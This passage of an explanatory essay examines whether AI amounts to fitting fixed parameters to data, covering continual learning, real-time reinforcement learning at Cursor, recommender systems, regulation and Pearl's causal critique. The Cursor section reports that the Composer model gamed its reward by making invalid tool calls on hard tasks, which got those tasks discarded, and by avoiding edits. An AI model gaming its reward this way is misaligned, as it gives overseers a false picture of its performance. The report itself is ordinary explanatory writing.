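# Is all current AI data-fitting with fixed parameters, and has anything else been conceived?

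## What it means to fit a model to data, and what can be fixed

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) in everyday use comes from machine learning. Engineers pick a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, a training program adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs score well on a large body of examples, and a company then releases the result as a chatbot, translator or speech recogniser. Some critics say that all AI is data-fitting, that the numbers and the goal they were adjusted to meet stop changing once training ends, and that nobody has even conceived of AI that works another way. Their opponents answer that systems do change in use, or that researchers have already designed and built alternatives. The two sides often mean different things by "fixed", because at least four different things in such a system can stay fixed. Fitting a straight line to three points shows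 how they differ.

### Three points and a line

Suppose a gardener measures a seedling at the end of each week and writes down 2, 3 and 5 centimetres. The data are three pairs, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and the gardener wants to predict the height in week 4. The simplest model to try is a straight line, y = wx + b, where x is the week and y the height. The slope w and the intercept b are the line's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. (In neural networks people usually call them weights.) *Fitting* the line means choosing parameter values that make its predictions score well, and *training* is the procedure that chooses them.

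The usual rule for scoring a line is least squares. Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *Linear Regression* recounts that Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805 for working out the orbits of comets. The method squares each miss, meaning the vertical gap between the line and a measurement, and adds up the squares. The best line is the one with the smallest total, which a short calculation can find. The average week is 2 and the average height is 10/3. Multiplying each week's deviation from the average by the matching height's deviation and adding the products gives 3. The squared deviations of the weeks add up to 2, so the best slope is 3/2 = 1.5. The best line also passes through the point of averages, so b = 10/3 − 1.5 × 2 = 1/3. It misses the three measurements by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6 of a centimetre.

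In week 4 the seedling measures 9 centimetres, but the line fitted to the first three weeks predicts 6.33. If the gardener leaves the line alone, it is a *frozen model* and will keep predicting 6.33 for week 4, whatever new measurements come in. If the gardener refits it to all four points, the line becomes y = 2.3x − 1 and predicts 8.2. Only the parameter values have changed. The first sense in which a model can be fixed concerns whether, and how often, its parameters are refitted.

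The refitted line still misses week 4 by 0.8, and it fits the first three weeks worse than the old one did. The seedling's growth curves upwards, and a line can't. This limit comes from the *model form*, the structure that determines which functions the parameters can express. A parabola, y = ax² + bx + c, has three parameters. Fitted to the first three weeks alone, it comes out as 0.5x² − 0.5x + 2 and predicts 8 for week 4. That is almost as close to the truth as the refitted line, whose fit included the actual week 4 value of 9. The evidence for the parabola is this prediction rather than its perfect fit to the first three weeks, since a parabola can pass through any three such points. Refitted to all four points, it has a sum of squared misses of 0.05, against 2.3 for the best line.

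After choosing a form, the modeler must still decide what counts as a good fit. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania name the family of candidate models and the definition of "approximating" as the two key decisions in designing a learning algorithm. The second decision fixes the *objective*, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. Suppose the gardener adds up the sizes of the misses without squaring them. The best line through the first three points is then y = 1.5x + 0.5, which predicts 6.5 for the fourth. When the 9 comes in, this line's total miss is 3, and no other line does better, though several tie with it. A gardener who refits under this rule may therefore leave the line unchanged.

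With messier data, the choice of objective can matter a great deal. Dive into Deep Learning takes twenty points lying exactly on y = 2x, replaces one value with 10,000, as a typo might, and fits a line through the origin. Minimizing squared error gives a slope of 22.88, while minimizing absolute error gives 2.00.

The last of the four things is the *representation*: the variables, concepts or symbols in which a system describes its problem and its possible answers. The gardener's table has one column for weeks and one for heights. If the seedling shot up because somebody moved it to a warm windowsill, no slope, curve or scoring rule can take temperature into account, since nobody measured it. The distinction between representation and form is partly a matter of convention. A parabola in x is also a weighted sum of x and x², so the same change can be described as a new form or as an extra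 column. But temperature can't be calculated from the week numbers in this way.

### From a line to a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", after which "deserved" should get a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one. The line has two parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3 has about 175 billion. The model form is usually a transformer, a layered network of simple units that can give more weight to the parts of the text that matter most for the prediction.

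In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, the objective has the same role as squared error in the seedling example. For each position in the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "deserved" and the model gave it probability 0.2, the loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). The loss is 0.69 at probability 0.5 and zero at probability 1. Training lowers the average loss over a vast collection of text.

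No formula delivers the best 175 billion values in one go, as it did for the best slope. Training goes by small steps, and the line shows what a step is. Take the frozen line and the new point (4, 9). The prediction minus the measurement is 6.33 − 9 = −2.67. One step of *gradient descent* changes the parameters by

w ← w − η · x · (wx + b − y)

b ← b − η · (wx + b − y)

where η is a small number, the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the slope moves from 1.5 to 1.607, the intercept from 0.333 to 0.36, and the prediction for week 4 from 6.33 to 6.79. For a language model the rule has the same shape:

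θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss on a batch of text, and ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with another batch.

The choice of batch matters. If the gardener keeps taking steps on the new point alone, the line ends up passing through 9 in week 4, but its miss in week 3 grows from 0.17 to 1.87. Neural networks show a far more serious version of this, called catastrophic forgetting. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) makes it one of its main criticisms, and treats mixing old examples back in as a workaround that becomes impractical as the number of old examples grows. *Continual learning* means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping what was learned before.

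Pre-training yields a model that continues text. To get one that answers questions, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then by *reinforcement learning*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as giving the model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The feedback may come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check where correctness can be verified, as in mathematics and programming. In the simplest version, the model produces an answer, an evaluator gives it a score r, and the step is

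θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log p(answer)

A good score makes that answer more likely next time, and a bad score makes it less likely. If r is 1 and human text replaces the model's own answer, this is the same as the pre-training step. So reinforcement learning is also fitting, but to reward. Whether it is fitting to *data* depends on how broadly "data" is defined. The scores are a kind of data, but a person doesn't need to have written the answers that earn them. A critic who pictures a machine imitating existing text is describing only pre-training.

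All of these stages act on the same weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses this because many people imagine the later training as a removable filter on top of an untouched core. Then comes *deployment*, when a developer makes the trained model available for real use and the weights normally stop changing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the wording used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment. By 2024 it described a model as a component for turning inputs into outputs, whose parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment". The word "usually" is needed because developers release updated versions, and some experimental models adjust their weights while answering, a technique called test-time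 training.

Sun and colleagues propose calling the trained parameters and the architecture the *model*, and the model together with its interface and other components the *system*. The difference is easy to miss when a product keeps its name while the model behind it changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) addressed this problem for 129 models that visitors had compared blind on the website Chatbot Arena. It counted 106 as frozen: 33 that their vendors had published as dated, unchanging versions and 73 whose weights anyone could download as a single file. It treated names that can refer to different models over time separately.

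A model with fixed parameters can still respond to its input. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares it to a thermostat, which responds to every change in temperature using a rule that may never change. Similarly, a language model gives different answers to different instructions and examples while its weights stay the same.

| What can be fixed | In the seedling example | In a language model |
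|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | 1.5 and 1/3, until someone refits | The weights, normally unchanged between releases |
| Model form | A straight line | A transformer of a given size and layout |
| Objective | The sum of squared misses | Next-token loss, then reward |
| Representation | Week number and height | The list of tokens, chosen before training; internal features, formed during it |

Two entries in the last column need explanation. Developers choose a language model's tokens, but training produces its internal features, the patterns that the network's layers pick out. Those features then freeze along with the weights, so it is only partly right to say that the model's makers fix its representation. The objective also needs qualifying, because a frozen model in use isn't lowering any loss. The loss shaped the model's behaviour during training, and users can now give the model different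 tasks without changing the training objective.

### Three claims, three standards

With these terms in hand, the critics' position comes apart into three claims.

1. Every deployed AI system is a parameterised model fitted to data.
2. Its parameters and its objective stay fixed while it is in use.
3. Nobody has conceived of AI that works otherwise.

These claims are independent. If a company retrained its model every night, the second claim would be false of that product, but the first would still be true. And all deployed AI could be fitted to data and have fixed parameters even if many other designs had been published.

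"Conceived" also sets a different standard from "built" or "deployed". Somebody has conceived of a kind of AI once they have described how it would work in enough detail for another person to tell whether a given program fits the description. It is built when a program runs and someone has observed what it does, and deployed when people outside the laboratory use it for real tasks. Decades can separate these stages. According to Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts theorised an artificial neuron in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1962 put such ideas into a form that a computer could run. Many researchers then abandoned the approach in the 1970s, and it came to wide public attention only with deep learning in the 2000s. The products on sale in 1975 would therefore have been a poor guide to the potential of neural networks.

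The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. The first two claims concern deployed systems, so a laboratory prototype would not refute them. The third is much stronger, so one well-specified design on paper would refute it, even if nobody could afford to run it, though such a design would give no reason to expect a working product.

Taken literally, the third claim is false. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) explains that *non-parametric* models do not infer parameters from the data. The simplest of them keeps the measurements and returns the nearest one. For week 4 it gives 5 centimetres, and once the new measurement is in the table it gives 9, with no refitting. Programs built from hand-written rules are another case, and OECD's *What is AI?* counts them as AI. These are somewhat weak counterexamples, because a person still decides what to measure or which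 rules to write, and neither kind of system comes near a modern language model in range. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that nobody has conceived of a *general* AI without fitted parameters, or of one that sets its own objective, or of one that invents its own representation. A design might meet one of these three challenges and fail the others.

The complaint has several sources. The phrase *curve fitting* is associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom *AI and Social Theory* (2024) cites for the view that systems relying on it alone draw shallow inferences. The blog post *Outside the box* (2017) argues that a researcher builds an AI inside a box, whereas real intelligence is about finding the box and getting out. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI methods "merely means to analyze data". Erden gives the fullest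 version, describing modern machine learning as function approximation with tuned parameters and objecting that what people call learning from a prompt leaves those parameters unchanged. Yet Erden also proposes a different design paradigm, and so can hardly believe that nobody has conceived of one. Segessenmann and Stadelmann come nearer to the third claim when they write that researchers know "no viable approach" to artificial general intelligence, but their statement depends heavily on the word "viable", and the same chapter names models trained to predict the consequences of actions as a possible way forward.

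These complaints are about different fixed things. Erden objects chiefly to how the parameters change, or fail to. The box in the blog post is closer to a fixed representation. The Yale Review's essay, which says that a language model has no "self-generated desires or motivations", is about objectives. Lin observes that popular slogans inflate one real feature of current systems, such as training on data or the lack of learning in use, into an account of what such systems are or could become. This makes the complaint hard to assess and to answer. For example, a chatbot that learned from every conversation without forgetting anything would meet much of Erden's objection but would not address the one about motivations.

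## What deployed systems keep fixed and what they change

The first claim, that every deployed AI system is a parameterised model fitted to data, is false if any AI in use was not fitted to data. Route planners are a familiar example. A planner using the method that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959 finds the fastest route without any training. Suppose a driver wants to get from A to D, and the map gives 4 minutes for the road from A to B, 2 from A to C, 1 from C to B, 5 from B to D and 8 from C to D. The planner starts at A and repeatedly handles the place closest to A that it hasn't yet handled. The first is C, at 2 minutes. Going through C cuts the time to B from 4 minutes to 3 and gives a time of 10 minutes to D. B is next, and going through it cuts the time to D to 8 minutes, so the best route is A–C–B–D. If the road from C to B closes, the planner drops it from the map, runs the same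 procedure and returns A–B–D, at 9 minutes.

Several other kinds of program work without fitting parameters to data. A constraint solver drawing up a school timetable tries an assignment, works out what that rules out elsewhere, and goes back to change an earlier choice when two lessons need the same room. A proof checker accepts each line of a formal proof only if it follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. An expert system applies rules written by specialists, for instance to diagnose a disease from its symptoms.

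Whether these programs count as AI depends on the definition, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one in law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists logic- and knowledge-based techniques alongside machine learning as a second family of AI, which includes expert systems, deductive engines, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission excludes some uses of linear regression, so the gardener's fitted line may fall outside the definition while a medical program with no fitted numbers falls inside it. Conventus Law, in *Guidance On “AI systems”*, called the exclusion of mathematical optimisation odd, since many AI tools only solve optimisation problems.

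The first claim is therefore not true of every current system, but it is close to true of AI that handles ordinary language, photographs or speech across many subjects. The Commission describes its medical expert systems as "early generation" and its grammar-based language programs as "classical", and fitted models have largely replaced both. Even a route planner today may take its travel times from a model fitted to past traffic. People also choose a route planner's objective (the shortest time) and its representation (junctions and roads), so route planners don't answer the objection to fixed goals.

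### Chatbots

The second claim is that parameters and objective stay fixed in use. Some products do keep their weights for months, but others change them within minutes. Chatbots are in the first group. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A developer may collect users' reactions, but only to train a later version. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on its weights.

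Observers described deployed systems in much the same way over the following months. The newsletter Gradient Flow complained in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* that a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which treats that era as still to come and describes current models as writing notes to themselves from session to session.

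Those notes are why a chatbot can recall a user's name or job. Suppose a user says on Monday that she wants her answers in German. The software around the model saves this as a line of text, and on Tuesday it places the line in front of her new question. If θ again stands for the weights, x for the question and m for the saved note, the model's probability for an answer y changes from

p_θ(y | x) to p_θ(y | m, x)

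The input has grown, but θ is the same in both expressions. Retrieval also adds to the input, using relevant passages that software finds on the web or in a collection of documents. With tools, the model's output includes a request to run a program, such as a calculator or a file search, and the result is added to the input as text. Engineers call the prompts, tools, memory files and code around a model its *harness*. A company can change the harness every day without changing the model.

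How much this can achieve depends partly on how much text a model can take in at once. Transformer puts the limit for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels. But Patel doubts that any quantity of notes would be enough. In his analogy, a student tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and leaves, and the next beginner reads her notes before trying. Patel argues that no student will play well on a first attempt, however many came before, because the experience has to accumulate in a brain. This is persuasive for skills that people can't put into words, but less so for a firm's filing conventions, which a note can convey well. A trained model also doesn't come to most tasks as a beginner. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer quotes, expects that simply scaling up present systems will give something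 indistinguishable from human learning, though neither he nor Patel offers a measurement.

Notes are also easier to correct than weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

A few business customers do change weights, in a separate training step. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a layer's table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, those two tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, and training adjusts only those. According to Transformer, Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt its Gemini models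 in this way. The method suits small changes better than large ones. Once the customer deploys the adapted model, the added numbers normally stay fixed too.

Developers freeze a model's weights partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, but they also have other reasons. *Transformer* points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily make a chatbot racist. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same weights as the rest of its training, so later learning could unintentionally wear those refusals away.

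Companies also keep weights fixed partly because of cost. A company can serve one set of weights cheaply only if it uses them to answer a great many requests at the same time. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests, and that a person with a private, constantly changing copy might pay over 100 times as much for computing. A method that prevented forgetting would therefore not be enough by itself to change companies' decision to freeze weights.

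### From months to minutes

Factories have a stronger reason to update their models, because what they predict keeps changing. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, where models predict when machines will need maintenance. The data cover 25 product configurations. Each new configuration requires new training while older ones stay in production, and the machines generate too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch. The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which aims for decisions that still work tolerably when predictions are somewhat wrong. It compared this approach with several others, including ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better, and cost-related indicators were more than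 40% lower than with the alternatives.

The difference is large and the data come from real maintenance work, but experiments on a company's records are weaker evidence than a saving on a running production line. Commercial software has started to offer something similar. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual learning feature from MVTec, a maker of industrial vision software, for adapting to changing production environments.

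Cursor, a company that makes programming software, updates its model Composer far more often. Composer writes and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update cycle that takes about five hours. The company puts a *checkpoint*, a saved set of weights, into service and collects billions of tokens of interactions with users. It converts the users' responses into rewards, uses them to update all the weights, and tests whether the new checkpoint has become worse at anything. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one. This is the reinforcement learning described in the previous section, except that the score r comes from the responses of people using Composer in their work.

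To measure the effect, Cursor gave some users the old version of Composer 1.5 and others the new one. The new model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The size of the gains matters less to the second claim than the evidence that a company can run such a loop on a commercial product, with several new sets of weights in a day.

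The objective changed as well, but Cursor's engineers changed it themselves, while an automatic procedure updated the weights. Composer often has to make *tool calls*, which are requests to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. The model could therefore avoid a bad score on a hard task by making an invalid call, and it learned to do so on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers then began counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not unwritten code. Its rate of editing fell until the engineers noticed and changed the reward again.

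The second claim, "fixed in use", is true of each Cursor checkpoint, because its weights stay frozen while it serves. It is not true of the product, because each checkpoint serves for only a few hours and someone who uses the product for a week will have worked with many different sets of weights. Cursor also still makes ordinary releases alongside the live loop. It credits the larger improvements in Composer 2.5 to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, and built that version on the same openly available base model as Composer 2.

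Cursor had used the technique earlier on Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In Cursor's account, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) mentions Tab's several updates a day as one way companies work around the lack of continual learning. He did not count the updates as continual learning, because Tab does one narrow job.

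Recommendation systems have the shortest intervals between parameter updates. Many of them give every user and every video a short list of parameters and recommend a video when the two lists match well. For example, a user might have the list (1, 2) and a new video might start at (0, 0). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score of 0, which a standard formula converts into a 50% chance of a click. If the user does click, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the video's list to (0.05, 0.1). The score for this user rises to 0.25 and the predicted chance to 56%. Real systems are much more elaborate, but fast updates matter for the same reason. A new video's parameters are meaningless until people have clicked on it or ignored it, and interest in it may be over by the next day.

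In 2022, ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, described a recommendation system called Monolith. It trains on users' actions as they arrive and, within minutes, copies the changed parameters for users and items to the machines that serve recommendations. It copies the rest of the network's weights about once a day. Parts of one model can therefore change at very different rates, and the question of whether its parameters are fixed may have no single answer.

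Evidence about today's feeds is less direct. Transformer names social media algorithms as AI that continuously learns, but adds "kind of". The qualification is fair, because watching a feed respond at once to what someone views doesn't show whether its weights are changing. The feed may instead be a frozen model that takes the person's recent viewing as input, just as a chatbot takes in a saved note.

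### Where regulators draw the line

The EU AI Act's definition of AI covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission explains that "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a frozen model and a self-updating one both count as AI. The Commission defines adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input can produce a different result. This wording refers to behaviour and does not mention weights, so a chatbot that saves notes about its users might qualify as adaptive even though its model never changes.

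The Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or lending, if they keep learning. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires their developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a lending model wrongly turns down applicants from one district, the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid, so the next round of training lacks the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

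High-risk systems must also pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, and must pass it again after a substantial modification. *Recital 128* makes an exception for changes from continued learning if the maker determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. These are the rules as the EU adopted them in 2024. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the July 2026 amendments.

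The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. It has long distinguished *locked* algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones. Changing a locked algorithm in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily requires a new submission. A 2022 change in the law allows a manufacturer to include a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies for authorisation. The plan contains the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without applying again.

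Both regimes therefore permit weights to change after release, within limits that someone has reviewed beforehand. The rules are good evidence that officials take adaptive products seriously, but they reveal little about how many exist, since a legislature can regulate a product before anyone sells it. The paperwork may also lead some makers to keep the weights fixed in devices they could update.

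### A forecast for 2026

People inside the laboratories expected chatbots to move away from the slow end soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reported both remarks. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a blog post from early February, traces Douglas's prediction to the podcast *No Priors*. He probably made it in late 2025, because the post also quotes him on what "next year" would be like for office workers.

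The forecast is hard to score because Douglas didn't define "satisfying". Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, described a demanding standard to Transformer. A system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb what it learned without overwriting older memories. Wilf-Townsend's standard, a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, is easier to check. In December 2025 he wrote that no laboratory had released such a model.

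By December 2026, companies including Cursor and MVTec were selling partial versions of systems that learn from use. Gradient Flow counted more than 20 startups whose business centred on some form of learning from use, and found that saved memories and revised instructions were arriving well ahead of routine weight updates. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed had founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he is talking about what research can do, not about a product.

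None of this meets Liu's standard or Wilf-Townsend's. There is no sign that a leading laboratory has released a general chatbot that updates its weights from ordinary conversations, and in August Patel was still discussing what would happen once one worked. With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong if he meant that such a product would be released. If he meant that researchers would have a method they found satisfactory, we can't tell from the products on sale whether he was wrong, because a laboratory may use a method internally for months before releasing a product. Patel notes that Anthropic worked with its model Mythos from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June.

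### What users can't see

The evidence that chatbots keep their weights fixed comes mostly from descriptions by companies and close observers, and very little comes from inspection. When a model's weights are available for download, anyone can check for changes by comparing two copies of the file. Most people use chatbots that run on a company's own computers, where users can't do this, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says there is little transparency about how often those models change.

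Users cannot reliably tell whether a chatbot's weights have changed by asking it the same question twice. If it answers differently in June than it did in March, the company may have replaced the weights, but it may equally have rewritten the hidden instructions, connected a new search tool or saved a note about the user. The answer can also differ when nothing has changed, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Cursor's five-hour interval is public because the company chose to advertise it. If a competitor retrained its model every night without saying so, its users would struggle to distinguish that from an edited prompt.

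## Arguments that a system fitted to data stays within its data

Some critics object to fitting itself. They think that a system whose parameters come from data can only give back what the data contain, however often someone refits it. The best-known version of this argument comes from Judea Pearl, who said in 2018 that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". In a longer version of the remark, in SiliconANGLE's *Machine learning and AI* (2018), he calls the exercise "complex and nontrivial", so he was not objecting that the curves were too simple.

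### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest, *association*, covers what seeing X tells us about Y, as when an insurer works out how long smokers tend to live. The next, *intervention*, covers what happens to Y if somebody sets X, for instance by making people smoke. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X)), to distinguish it from the ordinary P(Y | X). The highest is the *counterfactual*, such as whether an 80-year-old who smokes five packs a day and is still alert would be as alert if he had never smoked. According to Pearl, nobody can answer a question on one level using only information from the levels below.

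For example, suppose 1,000 patients have a cold, and 500 take a pill (X = 1) while 500 do not (X = 0). Of those who took it, 400 recovered within a week (Y = 1), compared with 100 of those who did not. So P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. Two very different situations could have produced these figures.

In the first case, whether patients took the pill was random, and the pill raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.8. If a doctor gives it to the next 1,000 patients, about 800 will recover.

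In the second, the pill does nothing. A hidden fair coin, so to speak, has made half the patients robust. The robust ones all buy pills, and 80% of them recover quickly anyway. The others buy none, and 20% of them recover. If a doctor now gives everybody the pill, the result is

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

About 500 of the next 1,000 patients recover, the same number as before.

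Fitting can't distinguish these two cases. With the loss function used to pre-train language models, the best possible predictor has the same parameter values in both cases and the same average loss, 0.50 per patient. Data on a million more patients would only make the estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 more precise.

Even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions open. Suppose a trial establishes that 80% of people recover with the pill and 20% without it. These results don't determine the probability that a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it. If 20% of people recover either way, 60% only with the pill and 20% never, the probability is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The trial results would be the same if 80% recovered only with the pill and the other 20% only without it, but the probability would then be zero.

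The mathematics is right, but it applies to more than fitted models. A statistician who has only the table can't answer the question either, and neither can an expert system with hand-written rules. An extra assumption would help either of them, such as that no hidden trait affects both pill-taking and recovery. Pearl's remedy is to state such assumptions in a diagram of what influences what. A program can then work out whether the available data are enough to answer the question and, if so, which formula to use. Fitting is still needed to estimate the quantities in the formula.

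One reply to Pearl is that some fitted systems do intervene. Suppose a program tosses a coin to decide whether each patient gets the pill, and counts a recovery as a reward of 1. If the pill works, the average reward is 0.8 with it and 0.2 without it. If it doesn't, the average is 0.5 either way. The program still fits parameters to data, but the data come from its own actions, as in reinforcement learning.

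In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) put this point to Pearl, who accepted it and placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". Pearl didn't place it at level two because, he said, a program that has tried two chess moves can't infer anything about a third, or predict what happens if it takes two actions together. This is true of a program that keeps a separate average for each move. A neural network trained on millions of positions does make predictions about moves it hasn't tried, and strong chess programs rely on them, but these predictions aren't guaranteed to be right. If two drugs each raise the recovery rate from 20% to 50%, taking both might raise it to 80% or might poison the patient. To find out, someone has to test the combination or know how the drugs work.

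Text can also take a system up the ladder, because people write down the results of experiments and their explanations of them. Pearl told Mackenzie that he had overlooked this and had needed to reconsider his proof. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle from his own book, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. After some prompting, the chatbot answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl added that it would not apply the lesson to a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure, but that was an impression of one chatbot in 2023 and doesn't follow from the ladder. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about the interview, goes further than Pearl did and argues that a strong enough learner can pick up cause and effect from written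 descriptions, from its own actions, or from records of other agents' decisions and their results.

The mathematical result still holds. Pearl explained to Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because the articles they learn from already contain information from its upper levels. He repeated the point in January 2026 on the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, saying that language models summarise world models "authored by people like you and me" and do not discover them from data. For example, he said, a language model usually receives doctors' interpretation of hospital records. To test whether a machine could work as an "automated scientist", he proposed to Peterman giving it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and letting it run some experiments, without access to the internet's articles.

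This seems a fair account of where much of a language model's causal knowledge comes from. It is less convincing as evidence of a permanent limit, since medical students also get most of their causal knowledge from books. Pearl doesn't treat fitting as the obstacle. When Peterman suggested a robot that plays with toys at random and feeds the results to a language model, Pearl didn't deny that it would discover things, but he worried that it would come to treat people as part of the environment to be controlled.

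Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, argues that Pearl's remedy would not help because no computation can understand anything. If this is correct, it applies to route planners and causal diagrams as much as to neural networks, so it gives no reason to single out data-fitting.

### Functions and models

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche made a related argument in 2018. In his example, blowing air into a balloon raises a lever resting on top of it. Anyone can measure the lever's height for a few amounts of air and fit a curve that predicts the height from the amount of air. Darwiche called this a function. It can't be used to predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, but a person who knows how the device works, and so has what he called a model, can predict this without ever having seen the balloon pinched.

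Darwiche thought neural networks had revealed, surprisingly, that many abilities people associate with perception and language need only a function. He credited their success to larger datasets, faster computers, better methods of fitting, and the good fortune that some tasks were simple enough to fit. He thought lower standards had helped too, since early researchers wanted a program to understand a text before translating it, while people reading a foreign web page were happy with the gist. He compared the results to the abilities of animals, borrowing Pearl's remark that eagles see better than any machine but can't build a telescope.

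Much of this is now out of date. Darwiche's examples of tasks that fitted functions did badly included translating poetry, coping with strong accents, and playing Go without a search program. Fitted models now write working software, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so the comparison with eagles no longer holds. But Darwiche left open how far fitting would get on broader tasks with stricter standards, and did not predict a limit.

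One part of his distinction has held up better. By a function he meant something that gives its output directly, without reasoning. Systems that solve hard problems today often write out long chains of intermediate steps, call other programs and try again when a checker rejects the result. Training fitted their weights, but they no longer solve a problem by evaluating a fitted function just once.

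Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a newer version of the complaint in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says that developers can train a language model on common questions, but that there will always be many rarer ones on which it may produce nonsense. He wants systems to have a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with a world model could plan for a situation it had never encountered.

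But LeCun's own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is also a neural network fitted to data, so he objects to predicting every word or pixel rather than to fitting itself. In JEPA, an encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a description that leaves out unpredictable detail, and a predictor predicts the next description from the current one. Researchers train the two together.

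He also says that much of science consists of choosing a good representation. Seen from Earth, some planets appear to move backwards at times, and for centuries astronomers needed elaborate rules to predict this. Once they put the Sun at the center of their model, they could explain the backward motion as what an observer sees when one planet overtakes another. A system that only adjusted the numbers in the old rules would not have found the Sun-centered model.

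### New concepts and how to judge them

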